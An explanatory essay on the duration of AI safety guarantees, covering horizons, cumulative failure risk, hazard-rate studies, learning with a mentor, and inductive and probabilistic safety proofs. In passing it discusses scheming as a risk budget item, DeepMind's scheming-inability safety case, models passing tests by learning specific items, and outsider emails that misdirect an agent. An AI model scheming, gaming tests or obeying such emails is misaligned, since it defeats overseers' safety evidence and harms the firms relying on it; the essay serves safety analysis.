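# How Long an AI Safety Guarantee Lasts

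## What a safety guarantee says and when it ends

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release and usually publish an explanation of why a system is safe enough to use. That explanation rests on limited evidence, such as a few hundred trial runs, a few weeks of attacks by hired testers, or a mathematical argument about one version of the software. Far more people than took part in any test then use the system for months, while its developer keeps changing it. At some point the evidence no longer supports the claim that the system is safe enough to use.

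A safety guarantee is a claim that a stated system will avoid a stated harm under stated conditions, either certainly or with a stated probability. Its horizon is the stretch of use it covers. Few developers would call what they publish a guarantee, but "this model is safe to deploy" is a guarantee that omits most of these details.

There is little research on how long safety guarantees last. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers relevant to checking AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act over many steps. Of these, 105 were mainly about behaviour, and only 14 were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts show what researchers have studied but little about how good the work is.

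### The parts of a guarantee

Few safety guarantees have every part filled in. One of the clearest examples is in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which describes a fictional firm, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. The top-level claim in RobotCorp's argument is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months.

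The system in the guarantee is a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 model. Its configuration at any moment consists of the model version, the scaffold (the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions) and the set of permissions. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The conditions include the firm's checks on new code and the physical limits on its robots, because the argument depends on both. Barrett and colleagues allocate half of the allowed probability to harm that involves human malice and split the rest evenly between honest mistakes and scheming, meaning covert pursuit of a goal that the firm does not share. That leaves 1 in 40,000 for each of the last two.

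The example is useful only for its form. Nobody has gathered the evidence yet, and Barrett and colleagues list the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure as an open objection. The agent acts for three months, but RobotCorp counts harm over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code. A line of code the agent writes in its second week could injure someone six years later, and that injury would count against the guarantee. So one claim can have two time horizons, one for the system's actions and a longer one for their consequences.

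Safety arguments about real systems leave more out. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming. The argument did not define severe harm, so the reviewers supplied a definition: losses above $1 billion, a hundred deaths or more, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind extended the argument to "immediate successors" within four months but gave no measurable test of when that stopped being reasonable. The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release. They still praised it as unusually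 explicit by the standards of the field.

None of these requirements is specific to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary risk management as starting from a system's intended use, operating conditions and boundaries. The horizon is the easiest part to forget, and a probability means little without it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per quarter is a demanding target for an agent, but the same chance per task comes to about 25 failures a year for an agent that does 250,000 tasks a year.

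### What stands behind the claim

An evaluation is a planned test of what a system can do or how it behaves. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail. A proof shows mathematically that a property follows from stated assumptions. It can cover an unlimited number of steps, provided the assumptions describe the system people run.

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose, and backs each step with evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The paper's example of an objective is a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The time horizon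 is part of the scope, where a developer might state that the case is valid for two years.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a safety evaluation as an inference from test performance to behaviour in conditions the test did not include. The inference requires enough trials to tell a real difference from chance, and test inputs that resemble those of real use. It also requires that a pass reflect some general property of the system, since a model can also pass because it has learned to handle those particular test items. A longer test provides more trials but may not help with the other two requirements.

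### Units that do not convert

A horizon can be measured in steps (single actions or turns of the model), tokens of context (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), episodes (complete runs of a task, from start to end or reset), queries across all users, calendar time, or model versions. Red-teamers count attempts, laboratories that study long documents count tokens, and company policies mostly use calendar time. Combining this evidence requires converting between units, and the available conversions are poor.

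A guarantee limited to ten minutes would cover quite different coding-agent sessions from one limited to forty turns. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), the median session lasted between 3 and 12 minutes with most models and 29 minutes with one, but the median number of turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, stayed between 31 and 47. Tests can also have fewer steps than real use. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) puts several widely used agent benchmarks, or standard test sets, at about 8 to 30 steps and compares them with production runs of a hundred steps.

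The length of a run also depends on whether it is measured in clock time, context or episodes. For *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers kept a coding agent running for tens of hours. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the tool replaced earlier conversation with a shorter summary whenever the conversation grew too long, a process called compaction. After a few hours the agent still tended to slow down and fall into idle loops. The researchers therefore reset it every hour but kept its files, including memory notes that they told it to update five minutes before each reset. Whether this run counts as one episode or dozens depends on the fault being considered. For a fault in the live conversation, each reset starts a new episode. A false note in the memory files survives the resets, so for that kind of fault the whole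 run is one episode.

An hour of use can include several hours of work when a user runs agents in parallel. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, had three or more agents running at once at some point each week.

The same number of queries can carry different risks. One person whose program sends a query every half-minute, day and night, makes about a million queries in a year. A million people who each ask one question can reach that total in a day. The single user's queries may be near copies of one another, while the million people will between them ask things that no tester thought of. The developer may replace the model several times over the year, but is unlikely to do so within the day. But a year leaves time to notice a fault after the first few cases and fix it, while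 a day may not.

The natural unit for counting risk is the opportunity, an occasion on which the system could cause the harm in question. If the harm is an unauthorised payment, an agent may have dozens of opportunities during ten minutes in the accounts program and none during an hour of summarising reports without access to money. Converting opportunities into episodes or months requires an assumption about how people use the system, and any guarantee that relies on the conversion also depends on that assumption.

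### Two ways a guarantee ends

RobotCorp's guarantee ends after three months, even if nobody has changed the agent, because its horizon has run out. That date is known in advance. A guarantee can also end early, even on the second day, if a validity condition breaks. A validity condition is something that must stay true for the guarantee to hold, such as unchanged permissions or unchanged weights (the learned numbers inside a model that determine its output). In either case, the system may be as safe as before, but the guarantee is no longer a reason to say so.

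Some limits expressed as a length of time actually depend on a condition. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a buffer that allows for one year of expected improvement from better scaffolds and prompts. The developer must prepare a new case once the system's improvement uses up that buffer, even if this takes only four months.

The conditions a guarantee depends on often break without anyone noticing. Mirto and colleagues describe three common ways this happens: an agent's memory or the documents it retrieves drift, a tool changes its version or data format, or the surrounding work changes. In each case, the claim made at release can become outdated even though the system never fails a release test. Office software has many places where this can happen. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) lists what a workplace agent depends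 on, including models, prompts, tools, files, permissions and schedules. Many of these are controlled by people who have never seen the safety argument, such as an administrator who widens access to a shared folder without knowing that a guarantee depended on the old setting.

What an agent retains from earlier use can break a condition of the guarantee, even if nothing else changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that an agent which keeps information across sessions may stop behaving as it did at approval, and models that learn during use would also change their weights. Developers also break conditions deliberately, as part of normal product development. The DeepMind argument depended on the model lacking situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and skill at stealth. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's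 Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that situational awareness and the planning ability behind stealth make a product more useful, so while the case was still valid, the developer would be building the abilities that would void it.

A guarantee can be written to cover changes to the system. RobotCorp's claim covers every configuration that the agent has during the three months, including those created by future updates. An update therefore does not automatically end the guarantee, but supporting the claim requires evidence about software that does not exist yet. A claim about one fixed configuration is far easier to support, but it may expire with the next routine update. Safety engineers in older industries mostly deal with change by keeping the safety case up to date. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal safety case to the British nuclear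 industry in 1965 and describe it as a document that engineers maintain from early design until they retire the system. They criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. This is a fair criticism of emphasis, although Buhl and colleagues do call for updates at intervals or after particular triggers.

### Task length and planning are separate quantities

AI researchers often use "time horizon" differently, to mean the length of task that a model can complete, usually measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Both that length and the length of the tasks people delegate have grown fast. Johnston and colleagues found that in roughly the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. An agent may finish such a task in much less than eight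 hours, so the figure does not measure how long the agent worked or how long any guarantee lasts.

How far ahead a system plans is also different from how long its safety guarantee lasts. A lift controller plans a few seconds ahead but may have a guarantee that covers twenty years of service. A model that can finish a week's work may have safety evidence only from one-hour sessions. The two are related in one way, because as people delegate longer tasks, they run the system for longer than testers did.

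### An office agent with 500 clean test runs

Suppose a firm wants an AI agent that answers email, edits documents, keeps calendars and prepares payments. The firm counts three things as serious failures: sending confidential material to an outsider, destroying records that nobody can restore, and making a payment that nobody approved. Testers run 500 one-hour episodes and see no serious failures. The firm then gives the agent to 1,000 employees. If each employee runs one hour-long episode every working day, for 250 days a year, they will run 250,000 episodes in a year, 500 times as many as the testers did.

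| | In the test | In the year of use |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 500 episodes | About 250,000; the staff pass 500 around midday on the first day |
| Session length | One hour, then a reset | Usually an hour, but some people leave the agent running for days, with compaction |
| Memory | Empty at the start of each episode | Notes and files from earlier sessions |
| Requests | Tasks that testers wrote | Whatever 1,000 people ask, including vague and hurried requests |
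| Hostile input | None | Some emails from outsiders who try to misdirect the agent |
| Version | One model, one set of instructions | Several updates |
| Tools and access | A practice mailbox and copied files | Live accounts, with new tools and permissions during the year |
| Other agents | One agent at a time | Several at once on the same files |
| Delayed harm | Only what showed within the hour | Errors that surface months later |

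An agent that failed in one episode out of ten would almost certainly have failed at least once in 500, so the test gives the firm good reason to think that serious failures are uncommon in the kind of work it tested. The firm can also specify most of a guarantee, which would cover this version of the agent, with these tools and permissions, on tasks like these, in sessions of up to an hour that start with an empty memory. It still has to specify the probability and the horizon, and it wants the horizon to be a year.

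More testing of the same kind would narrow the gap in the amount of use but leave most of the other gaps unchanged. For example, another five thousand episodes that each start with an empty memory would not include any in which the agent acts on a mistaken note from the week before.

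## How small risks add up over time

The firm with the office agent wants its guarantee to last a year, or about 250,000 episodes, so it needs to know how the risk per episode adds up over that time. In the simplest case, the agent has the same probability of failure, p, at every opportunity, whatever happened earlier. It avoids failure at one opportunity with probability 1 − p and at all n opportunities with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

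If the chance of failure at each opportunity, p, is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5% over 100 opportunities, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99.99% over 10,000. Failure becomes more likely than not by the 693rd opportunity. Over n opportunities, the chance is close to n × p while that product is small, so doubling the use roughly doubles the risk. The chance never exceeds n × p, even when failures are linked.

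To keep the chance of any serious failure in 250,000 episodes below 1%, the firm needs a failure rate below about 1 in 25 million per episode. Its 500 clean test runs are far too few to show that the rate is that low.

### When the hazard changes

A constant p is rarely realistic. An agent may be more likely to misread an instruction just after misreading another, and less likely once it has settled into a routine. The hazard, which is the probability of failure at the next opportunity given no failure so far, can therefore vary between opportunities. If h(k) is the hazard at opportunity k, the chance of surviving n opportunities is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)). This formula doesn't assume independence, because each factor is already conditional on the earlier successes.

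*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this product to work out when failure becomes almost certain. Its experiments concern agents that break a safety rule the user gave many turns earlier, but the mathematics applies to any harm. Suppose the hazard at opportunity k is at least some fixed number b(k) after every possible failure-free history. If the sum b(1) + b(2) + b(3) + … grows without limit, the agent will eventually fail with probability 1. The proof takes four steps.

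1. To survive k opportunities, the agent must survive the first k − 1 and then not fail at the next. Its chance of surviving k is therefore at most (1 − b(k)) times its chance of surviving k − 1.
2. Applying this from the first opportunity to the nth gives a chance of survival of at most (1 − b(1)) × (1 − b(2)) × … × (1 − b(n)).
3. For any number x, 1 − x is no larger than e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. So the chance of survival is at most e raised to the power −(b(1) + … + b(n)).
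4. If the sum grows without limit, this quantity shrinks to zero. The chance of never failing cannot be larger than the chance of surviving the first n opportunities, for any n, so it is zero too.

When the lower bound is the same number b for every opportunity, the first two steps show that the chance of failure within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − b)^n. Shen and colleagues stress that n counts opportunities for harm, not turns of conversation.

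If every hazard is above zero, the chance of survival can either fall towards zero or level off above it, depending on how quickly the hazards shrink. Suppose the hazard at opportunity k is 1/(k+1), which gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving n opportunities is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which cancels to 1/(n+1). This is 1% after 99 opportunities and keeps falling towards zero. If the hazard is 1/(k+1)² instead, it runs 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the product cancels to (n+2)/(2(n+1)). This is 75% after the first opportunity and falls towards 50%. The first hazards have an infinite sum, while the second add up to about 0.64.

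Shen and colleagues give a similar counterexample in which the hazard halves each time and the chance of surviving forever is about 29%. They also point out that an agent may enter a region of states verified as safe, after which the hazard is zero. Clearing the context or restating the safety rule may also lower the hazard enough that the conclusion no longer follows. The proposition therefore doesn't imply that every unpredictable agent must eventually fail. It applies only where something keeps the hazard from falling too fast, and a developer would have to check whether that is true of a particular system.

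### No deployment is infinite

An obvious objection is that every system gets retired, so a theorem about what eventually happens under endless use may not apply to a system that runs for three years.

The objection is correct about the limit. Take a hazard of 1/(1,000(k+1)), which starts at 1 in 2,000 and falls slowly. Its sum is infinite, so the system will eventually fail, yet it has about a 98% chance of getting through a billion opportunities. With a hazard of 1/(k+1)², the sum is finite and a system has a good chance of surviving forever, but a quarter of such systems fail at the first opportunity. Whether the sum is infinite is therefore a poor guide to the risk over any period that a firm would care about.

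The objection does not affect the finite formula, where the risk depends on how the number of opportunities compares with 1/p. If the office agent's hazard never drops below 1 in 100,000 per episode, the chance of a serious failure within the year is at least 92%. If the hazard stays at 1 in a billion, the chance is about 0.025%, and the firm can reasonably ignore what would happen over a million years.

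### A system that may have no flaw

The hazard can fall even if nothing about the system improves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a certain kind of flaw, which would give it a 1 in 100 chance of failing at each opportunity. Without the flaw, it would never fail in this way. The risk at the first opportunity is 1 in 1,000, as in the constant case above, but the cumulative risks soon diverge.

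| Opportunities | Chance of failure, constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of failure, 10% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10.0% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 10.0% |

The risk stops rising at 10% because only a flawed system can fail, and a flawed system has almost certainly failed by the thousandth opportunity. A long record without failures is therefore evidence that the system is flawless. After 500 opportunities without a failure, the hazard has fallen to about 7 in a million. The hazards shrink quickly enough that their sum is finite, so the proposition about certain failure does not apply.

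This is the best case for trusting experience, but it depends on "flawless" meaning a hazard of exactly zero. If the good systems fail once in a million opportunities, the risk stays near 10% for a while and then climbs again. The reasoning also depends on keeping the same system. If a developer releases 20 versions in turn, each with its own 10% chance of a flaw, and people use each version long enough for a flaw to show, the chance of at least one failure is 88%. Copies of a single version, however, share its flaws, so a thousand employees who use the same model either all have the flawed one or all have the good one.

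### Do agents have a half-life?

Most measurements of how hazard changes come from tests of whether agents can finish long tasks. These measurements help explain how errors build up, but they do not give a rate of harm, because an agent can give up on a task without damaging anything or complete it while breaking a safety rule.

The main data come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), in which the research organisation METR compared how often AI agents completed tasks with how long the tasks took people. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the pattern could be explained by a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would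 complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and to succeed 99% of the time, about one-seventieth as long. Ord's explanation was that a long task is made up of smaller ones, that the agent must get all of them right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

A constant hazard fitted the data only approximately. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the length for 50%, whereas a constant hazard would make it about three times shorter. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve's "shape" parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant, lower if the hazard falls as the task goes on, and higher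 if it rises. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so Ord concluded that the hazard falls for both.

That conclusion has a weakness, which Ord had noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Tasks differ in difficulty, just as the systems in the table differ in whether they have a flaw. If some tasks have a high constant hazard and others a low one, the average hazard across all of them will appear to fall. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any Weibull curve with a shape below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one, so measuring the curve more precisely would not show how the hazard changes within a task.

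Zhao gets around this by using METR's repeated runs of many tasks. If every task has a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as hard as succeeding once at a 60-minute task with the same difficulty per minute. If the hazard fell during a task, the second half-hour of the long task would be easier than a fresh start, so the equivalent single task would have to be longer than 60 minutes. If the hazard rose, it would be shorter. For the strongest models, Zhao estimates that the equivalent task was typically about 39 minutes long in one release of METR's data and 43 minutes in another.

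Zhao's main analyses found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For each of the five strongest models in the earlier data release, the results suggested a rising hazard. In the later release, three of five models showed a rise when Zhao compared runs from separate batches, but none of ten did when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, which nobody can check with these data. An agent that always solves some tasks and never solves others would appear to have a steeply rising hazard, even if it never got worse during a task.

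In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their error rate rose as the task went on. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to vary the number of wrong answers in it. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. This happened with larger models too, but not with Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

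So the hazard rose in at least one setting, and a different way of running the model removed one cause of the rise. No comparably direct evidence shows that the hazard falls during a task. Hazard may also be the wrong way to think about these data. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats longer tasks as harder ones, using a task's length as a difficulty rating similar to a chess player's Elo rating, and fits the results about as well.

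The disagreement has large practical effects at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data almost equally well, but the task length for 99% success on the Weibull curve is one-twentieth of that on METR's. Anyone who estimates very rare failures by extending a curve from common ones could be wrong by a similar factor.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The chance of at least one failure matters most when even one would be unacceptable. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure at each of 10,000 opportunities, the office agent would fail ten times on average. If each failure means restoring a document from a backup, the repairs are small, and after the first the firm can look for the cause and lower the hazard. If a failure sends a confidential file to a competitor, the firm cannot undo the leak, even if it later fixes the cause. Shen and colleagues make the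 same distinction between failing at a task, which the agent can usually retry, and breaking a safety rule, which may do damage that later success cannot make up for.

Most theory about learning assumes that mistakes are recoverable. In online learning, where an agent learns while it acts, the usual goal is for the average error per round to shrink towards zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds does well by this standard, but the standard is unsuitable when a single mistake could be fatal.

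In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replaced that goal with avoiding catastrophe. In each round, the agent faces a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it in every round. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. But it can apply the mentor's advice to similar situations, because the paper assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

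The first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks toward zero, there is always some environment in which the agent's regret approaches 1. In that environment, the agent would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, while the mentor would be perfectly safe.

The proof builds such an environment, in which situations are points on a line divided into many short sections. Each section has one right action out of two, and knowing the right action in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that has not asked about a section must guess, and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, because the sections are short and the environment must satisfy the rule about similar situations. But there are far more rounds than sections, so the small risks accumulate. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and a maximum risk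 of 1 in 20,000 per mistake, an agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then roughly 1 in 77,000.

This is a worst case, and most environments are not built to defeat the agent. Plaut and colleagues also proved a positive theorem for mentors whose behaviour is learnable. The agent must know a class of policies (rules for choosing actions) that includes the mentor's and is not too flexible. The class meets this condition if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner. A finite VC dimension, which limits how many situations the class can fit with every possible pattern of answers, is also enough if the situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated on a few points. The assumption about similar situations must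 hold in both cases.

Under these conditions, the agent's regret and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent in the proof follows the policies that have best matched the mentor so far. It occasionally asks for help at random, and it always asks when the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take.

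The first paper measured only safety, and an agent that does nothing useful can easily avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where actions change what happens later and nobody can reset the agent. They illustrate the difficulty with two unmarked doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying a door has no way to know beforehand which is better. With a mentor and much the same conditions as before, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while its rate of asking for help still falls to zero.

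When it takes many measurements to describe a situation, the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of rounds, so the rate of questions can fall very slowly. With ten measurements, and ignoring constant factors, the bound allows questions in about 53% of the first million rounds and about 39% of the first billion. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting the agent with a set of existing examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

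The agent also has to recognize every unfamiliar situation, which the paper describes as a major open problem. The office agent, for example, would have to notice when a routine-looking payment request is unlike any that a person has approved. The theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they guarantee little if the mentor is careless. If an employee approves one fraudulent payment in every thousand, an agent that had learned to behave the same way would carry the same risk.

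## Proofs that cover any number of steps

For some failures, a proof can show that the hazard is exactly zero at every opportunity, so no risk accumulates whether the office agent runs for a day or for ten years. Such proofs usually rely on an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every permitted step preserves.

### A spending limit that always holds

Suppose the firm sends all its agent's purchase requests through a payment gateway, a small program that keeps a running total of the agent's spending. For each request, the gateway adds the price to the total. If the sum is $10,000 or less, the gateway pays and stores the sum as the new total. Otherwise, it rejects the request and leaves the total unchanged. The firm can prove by induction that spending will never exceed $10,000.

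1. Base case: before the first request, the total is $0, which is within the limit.
2. Induction step: suppose the total is within the limit before some request. If the gateway pays, the new total is within the limit, because the gateway checked it. If the gateway refuses, the total has not changed. Either way, the total is still within the limit afterwards.
3. Conclusion: the total is within the limit at the start, so it is within the limit after one request, therefore also after two, and so on for any number of requests.

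This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its purchases. The total will stay within the limit even if the agent is confused or is following instructions from a criminal's email.

Gurfinkel and Ivrii (2017) give the general form in *K-Induction without Unrolling*. Every starting state must satisfy the invariant, every permitted step from a state that satisfies it must lead to another that does, and no bad state may satisfy it. The last condition is trivial for the gateway because the invariant is the safety claim itself.

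The gateway must also behave as the proof describes. Suppose the total is $9,500 and the gateway handles two $400 requests at the same time. Each check compares $9,900 with the limit and passes, so the agent spends $10,300. The proof contains no error, but it applies only to a gateway that finishes one request before starting the next. This is a validity condition, and a programmer who speeds up the gateway could break it without knowing that the proof exists.

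### When a true property fails the induction step

A slightly different gateway shows why these proofs can be hard to find. It stores two numbers, the amount spent and the remaining allowance, which start at $0 and $10,000. It pays for anything that costs no more than the remaining allowance, then adds the price to the amount spent and subtracts it from the allowance.

Spending still never exceeds $10,000, but the induction step now fails. The step must hold for every state in which spending is within the limit, including one with $9,900 spent and $5,000 remaining. From there, the gateway would pay for a $4,000 purchase, bringing spending to $13,900. The gateway can never reach that state, but the property "spending is at most $10,000" does not exclude it.

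The remedy is to prove the stronger property that the two numbers always add up to exactly $10,000 and the remaining allowance is never negative. This is true at the start, and every payment preserves it, because each one subtracts no more than the remaining allowance and adds the same amount to the other number. The stronger property also implies the original claim. Finding such a property can take ingenuity. Gurfinkel and Ivrii note that there is no efficient way to check whether an arbitrary property is an invariant, but an inductive one, like the property above, is easy to validate.

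Another remedy, k-induction, keeps the original property but assumes that it holds in k states in a row before proving it for the next. Ordinary induction assumes it for only one state. The base case of k-induction must therefore cover the first k states.

Gurfinkel and Ivrii illustrate this with four bits, x, a, b and c, which all start at 1. At each step, c becomes 0, b takes the old value of c, and a becomes 1 if either a or b was 1. The bit x becomes 0 only if x was 1 and the other three were all 0. The claim that x is always 1 is true because a stays at 1. Ordinary induction fails on the state where x is 1 and the rest are 0, because x is 0 in the next state. But x is 0 in the only state that can lead to this one. Therefore x cannot be 1 in two consecutive states and then become 0, so induction with k = 2 succeeds.

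k-induction is useless in practice for the two-number gateway. Starting from an impossible state with nothing spent and $20,000 remaining, an agent could make a million one-cent purchases before the next one broke the limit, so k would have to exceed a million. Hardware can need a much smaller k. In *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000) found that a low k was enough for most of the circuits they tried, although they expected some systems to be too deep for the method.

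Plain k-induction can also fail for every k, because a system might circle any number of times among unreachable states that satisfy the property before moving to a bad state. If the proof considers only paths that never visit the same state twice, every true invariant of a finite system has some k that works. But the solver must then compare every pair of states along the path, so a path ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

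### Checking only the first k steps

Bounded model checking uses similar tools, but its guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps. A solver searches every possible sequence of up to k steps for one that ends in a bad state. If it finds one, engineers can use that exact sequence to locate the fault. If it finds none, the system is safe for k steps but may still reach a bad state at step k + 1.

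Suppose that when the gateway starts a new log after 1,000 payments, a programming mistake resets the running total to zero. A bounded check of 500 steps covers every possible sequence of 500 requests, far more than any tester could try, and finds no fault. A proof by induction would fail because resetting the total does not preserve the invariant.

A check limited to k steps can sometimes cover any number of steps. A finite system has a longest path from the start that never repeats a state. Sheeran and colleagues explain that once k reaches the length of that path, the search has covered every state the system can reach. Their example is a circuit that passes a single 1 around a ring of three bits. It has only three reachable states, so a search of two steps covers them all. An office agent's state includes the contents of a mailbox, so no search of this kind could finish.

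### When each step involves chance

Many systems have no useful invariant because chance affects what they do. A strong enough gust could tip over almost any walking robot, so nobody can prove that it will never fall. We may still be able to prove that the risk of a fall stays low.

A score then replaces the invariant, giving each state a number that is never negative, at least 1 in every unsafe state, and at most γ (gamma) at the start. If the score never rises on average from one step to the next, whatever the current state, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most γ. Mathematicians call such a score a non-negative supermartingale. The bound follows from Ville's inequality, which Ville published in 1939 according to *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025).

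*SCARCE* (2026) gives a short proof that considers runs of N steps, stopped early if the score reaches 1. The score does not rise on average, and stopping early cannot change that, so the average score at the end is still at most γ. Every run that stopped early ends with a score of at least 1, and no run ends below 0, so the average is at least the share of runs that stopped early. That share is therefore at most γ. The argument works for every N, so the bound holds however long the system runs.

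*Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) uses gambling, a more familiar case, to explain the inequality. Someone who starts with $1 and plays only games that are fair or worse has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20, even if they never stop playing.

A bound that holds for all time requires strong assumptions about the system. If the hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, failure is eventually certain, so no valid score can start below 1. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, point out that infinite-horizon results of this kind assume a stable system whose noise vanishes as it settles. A robot that always faces some risk from the wind does not meet these conditions.

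Jagtap and colleagues therefore allow the score to rise by up to c per step on average. The chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most γ + cT. The proof uses a new score, equal to the old score plus c for each remaining step. Each step removes one c, which cancels the permitted rise, so the new score never rises on average. It starts at no more than γ + cT and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, so Ville's inequality gives the bound.

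With γ = 0.001 and c = 0.000001, the bound is 0.002 at 1,000 steps and 0.101 at 100,000. At a million steps it is 1.001, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The system may still be very safe at that point, and a better choice of score might prove it. For an acceptable risk r, the horizon is (r − γ)/c steps. A firm that accepts a 1% risk could rely on this proof for 9,000 steps, and dividing c by 10 would extend that to 90,000.

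### Neural networks small enough to verify

Researchers have found invariants for neural networks that control physical systems, where a short list of numbers describes each state. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) studied networks that draw their weights from bell-shaped distributions each time they choose an action. These distributions allow any value, so there is nearly always a small chance of an unsafe action.

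Lechner and colleagues removed that chance by discarding any weights too far from their averages. They then looked for a set of states that included every starting state but no unsafe ones, and that the system could not leave with any of the remaining weights. They trained a second network to identify such a set and checked it with a solver. Whenever the solver found a way out of the set, they added that case to the training data and tried again.

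They tested this on an unstable linear system, a pendulum that the controller must keep upright, and a task in which it must avoid an approaching intruder. Each task had only two or three state variables. The best version of the method produced a proof for each of the six networks in under 15 minutes. Without the extra training on failed cases, it succeeded for only one. The proofs cover unlimited time, but only if the rest of the system follows the equations that the researchers gave the solver.

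Later work handles larger systems by exploiting special structure. In *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The aim was to prove that the concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe limit, no matter how many doses the patient receives.

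Sirman and colleagues used a solver that could handle only linear properties of the network. It checked that, whenever the current concentration is within the limit, the network chooses a dose that would add, at its peak, no more than the room left below the limit. They then proved the rest by induction in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, showing that this property keeps the concentration within the limit after any number of doses. The base case is the first dose. In the inductive step, the next dose comes only after the earlier ones have peaked, so their combined effect is already falling and the new dose fits into the remaining room.

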